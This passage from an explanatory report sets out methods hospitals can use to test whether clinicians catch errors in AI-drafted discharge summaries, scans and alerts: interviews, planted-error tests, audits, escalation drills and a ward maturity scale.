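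Interviews reveal what people know, but not what they do. A doctor may correctly explain that the tool lists stopped drugs and then sign a summary that contains one. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment were confident in drafts whose errors they had missed. An interview can therefore reveal a problem if a user can't describe an error pattern or name a responder, but correct answers don't show that the user would catch the error.

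### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure detection is to give users outputs that contain known errors, as the experiments on patient messages and sepsis doses did. A hospital can do this on a smaller scale. It might take 20 old discharge summaries drafted by its tool, remove anything that identifies the patients, plant errors in four of them and ask ten doctors to review all 20. It can use the 16 sound drafts to measure how often doctors "correct" something that was right.

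The errors should resemble the ones the tool makes, including omissions. The hospital should use a training copy of its software, because someone could forget to remove a false diagnosis from a live record, or another clinician could act on it first.

Suppose the ten doctors each see the same four errors, and together they catch an error in 24 of the 40 chances they have. The detection rate is 60 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent. The range is probably wider than that because all the doctors saw the same errors. A test of this size is large enough to show that doctors miss many errors, but not that a training course has raised the rate from 60 to 65 percent.

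The test is far too rough for judging individuals. A doctor who catches 60 percent of errors in the long run would catch one or none out of four about 18 percent of the time. If managers used the test to identify careless doctors, they would often pick the wrong ones, and everyone else would become less open about mistakes.

The test takes fairly little staff time. At two minutes a draft, ten doctors would need less than seven hours in total, plus a clinician's time to prepare the errors. The main limit is that people who know they are being tested will probably look harder, especially when one draft in five is faulty, so they are likely to catch more errors than they would in ordinary work. Running half the sessions at the end of a night shift, with the usual interruptions, would at least show how much worse detection gets when people are tired.

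### Auditing what people accepted

An audit avoids this problem because it uses work that staff have already done. For a drafting tool, a clinician who didn't review the original drafts compares each unedited draft with the patient's record to list its errors, then checks which ones remain in the final document. This gives a detection rate for each type of error. The paediatric discharge trial showed that an edit count can't provide this.

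Audits are slow when errors are rare. If 5 percent of drafts are faulty, 100 drafts will contain about five faulty ones, too few to estimate reliably how often doctors catch them. The auditor would have to read 600 drafts to find about 30 faulty ones, which would take 150 hours at 15 minutes each. She could save time by choosing patients whose medicines changed during their stay, but the result would apply only to patients like them. She will also miss some errors, so a second auditor should read a portion of the same drafts.

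The hospital has to keep the unedited drafts and whatever they were based on. This is awkward for ambient scribes, because if the hospital has deleted the recording, the auditor can't tell whether the draft or the final note was accurate. The hospital could ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings a little longer.

For tools that produce a label or a score, the equivalent is to sample the outputs that users accepted. Hospitals tend to look at overrides because software can count them, but that count never includes errors that users didn't notice. A second radiologist could read a random sample of the scans that both the AI and the first radiologist called normal, without knowing either opinion. For a sepsis alert, the sample should include patients who didn't trigger an alert.

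If one accepted output in 100 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one error. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires a sample of about 300. The second reader may also be wrong, and some missed cancers aren't visible on the scan and are discovered only when the patient falls ill. The sample also doesn't show whether the first radiologist looked at the right spot and dismissed it or never looked there.

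A hospital could review every AI interaction instead of a sample. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes ANNA, an AI assistant at the health system WellSpan that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. WellSpan has a person review every interaction before it gives the system more autonomy. If each review took three minutes, checking a month's calls would take 7,000 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time staff. The reviewers would also be looking for rare faults among many ordinary calls, which people do badly. WellSpan could plant a few faulty calls among the recordings to measure how many its reviewers catch.

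### Timing the response

An escalation drill tests what happens after someone has noticed an error. The assessor gives a nurse a made-up fault, such as a discharge tool that has started doubling doses, and asks her to report it as if it were real. The assessor then records how long it takes for a person to answer, for someone who understands the tool to give advice, for someone with authority to decide whether to switch it off, and for the ward to be working without it. The nurse should say early in the call that it's a drill, so that nobody leaves a sick patient to respond.

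How quickly a hospital should respond to a reported AI error depends on the harm the error could cause. A report about infusion advice that could hurt a patient within the hour needs an answer in minutes, while a report that a scribe tends to misspell referring doctors' names can wait until the next day. Drills can also expose delays like those Duke's nurses faced when they phoned emergency doctors about sepsis.

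Five drills might take a day of staff time in total, but some of that time is in the middle of the night, and the people woken may resent it. Five is also too few for an average to be informative. If the responder answers within ten minutes four times and doesn't answer at all the fifth time, the unanswered call is the result to investigate. A drill also begins with an error the assessor has pointed out, so a hospital could do very well in drills even if its staff rarely notice real errors.

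A hospital with 100 AI tools can't do all of this for each one. It could hold interviews for every tool, which takes a few hours, and reserve planted errors, audits and drills for tools that could do serious harm before anyone noticed. It should repeat these checks after a major update from the supplier, because staff may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

### One ward, from weak answers to strong ones

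Suppose a 28-bed medical ward uses AI to draft discharge summaries, and the tool sometimes lists drugs that doctors stopped during the stay. Patients may then start taking them again at home. An assessor interviews a junior doctor, a ward sister (the nurse in charge), a clerk and an agency nurse on a night shift. The scale below is an illustration, not a published standard, and nobody has tested whether wards that score higher have safer patients.

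| Level | What staff say | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No shared answer | "I'd notice if it looked wrong." "I suppose I'd tell IT." | No two people name the same responder |
| 1. On paper | "There's a policy on the intranet." | The policy names an AI lead who left in March |
| 2. Known by day | The doctor and the sister describe the problem with stopped drugs and give the new lead's number | At 2 a.m. on Sunday the number goes to voicemail, and the agency nurse has never heard of it |
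| 3. Working at all hours | The agency nurse gives the same answers as the sister, reading the number from a card on her badge | The duty manager answers a drill in four minutes and knows how to switch off the tool, and the ward goes back to its template |
| 4. Measured and improved | The junior doctor describes an error she reported and the reply she received | The hospital knows how many errors its doctors miss, has acted on the result and has tested again |

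A ward may do well on one question and badly on another, and its overall level should then be the lower of the two. For example, its doctors may know exactly which errors to look for, but their checking doesn't help a nurse who needs the tool switched off if nobody answers the phone.

Moving from level 0 to level 3 is mostly organisational work. Someone has to update the policy, put a responder on the rota and print the cards. Moving to level 4 means testing whether staff catch errors, and the hospital may not like the results. Suppose everyone on a ward gives the right answers in interviews, but when the hospital plants stopped drugs in old drafts, doctors catch 31 of 40 during the day and only 19 of 40 at the end of a night shift.

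The hospital has the software show the current drug chart beside the draft, with any mismatch in red, and asks a pharmacist to check summaries written overnight before the patient leaves. It chooses these changes over reminding the night doctors to be careful, which would cost nothing but probably change little. In the next test, the night doctors catch 30 of 40 planted errors. The pharmacist now has to find the errors they miss, so the hospital tests her with planted errors as well.
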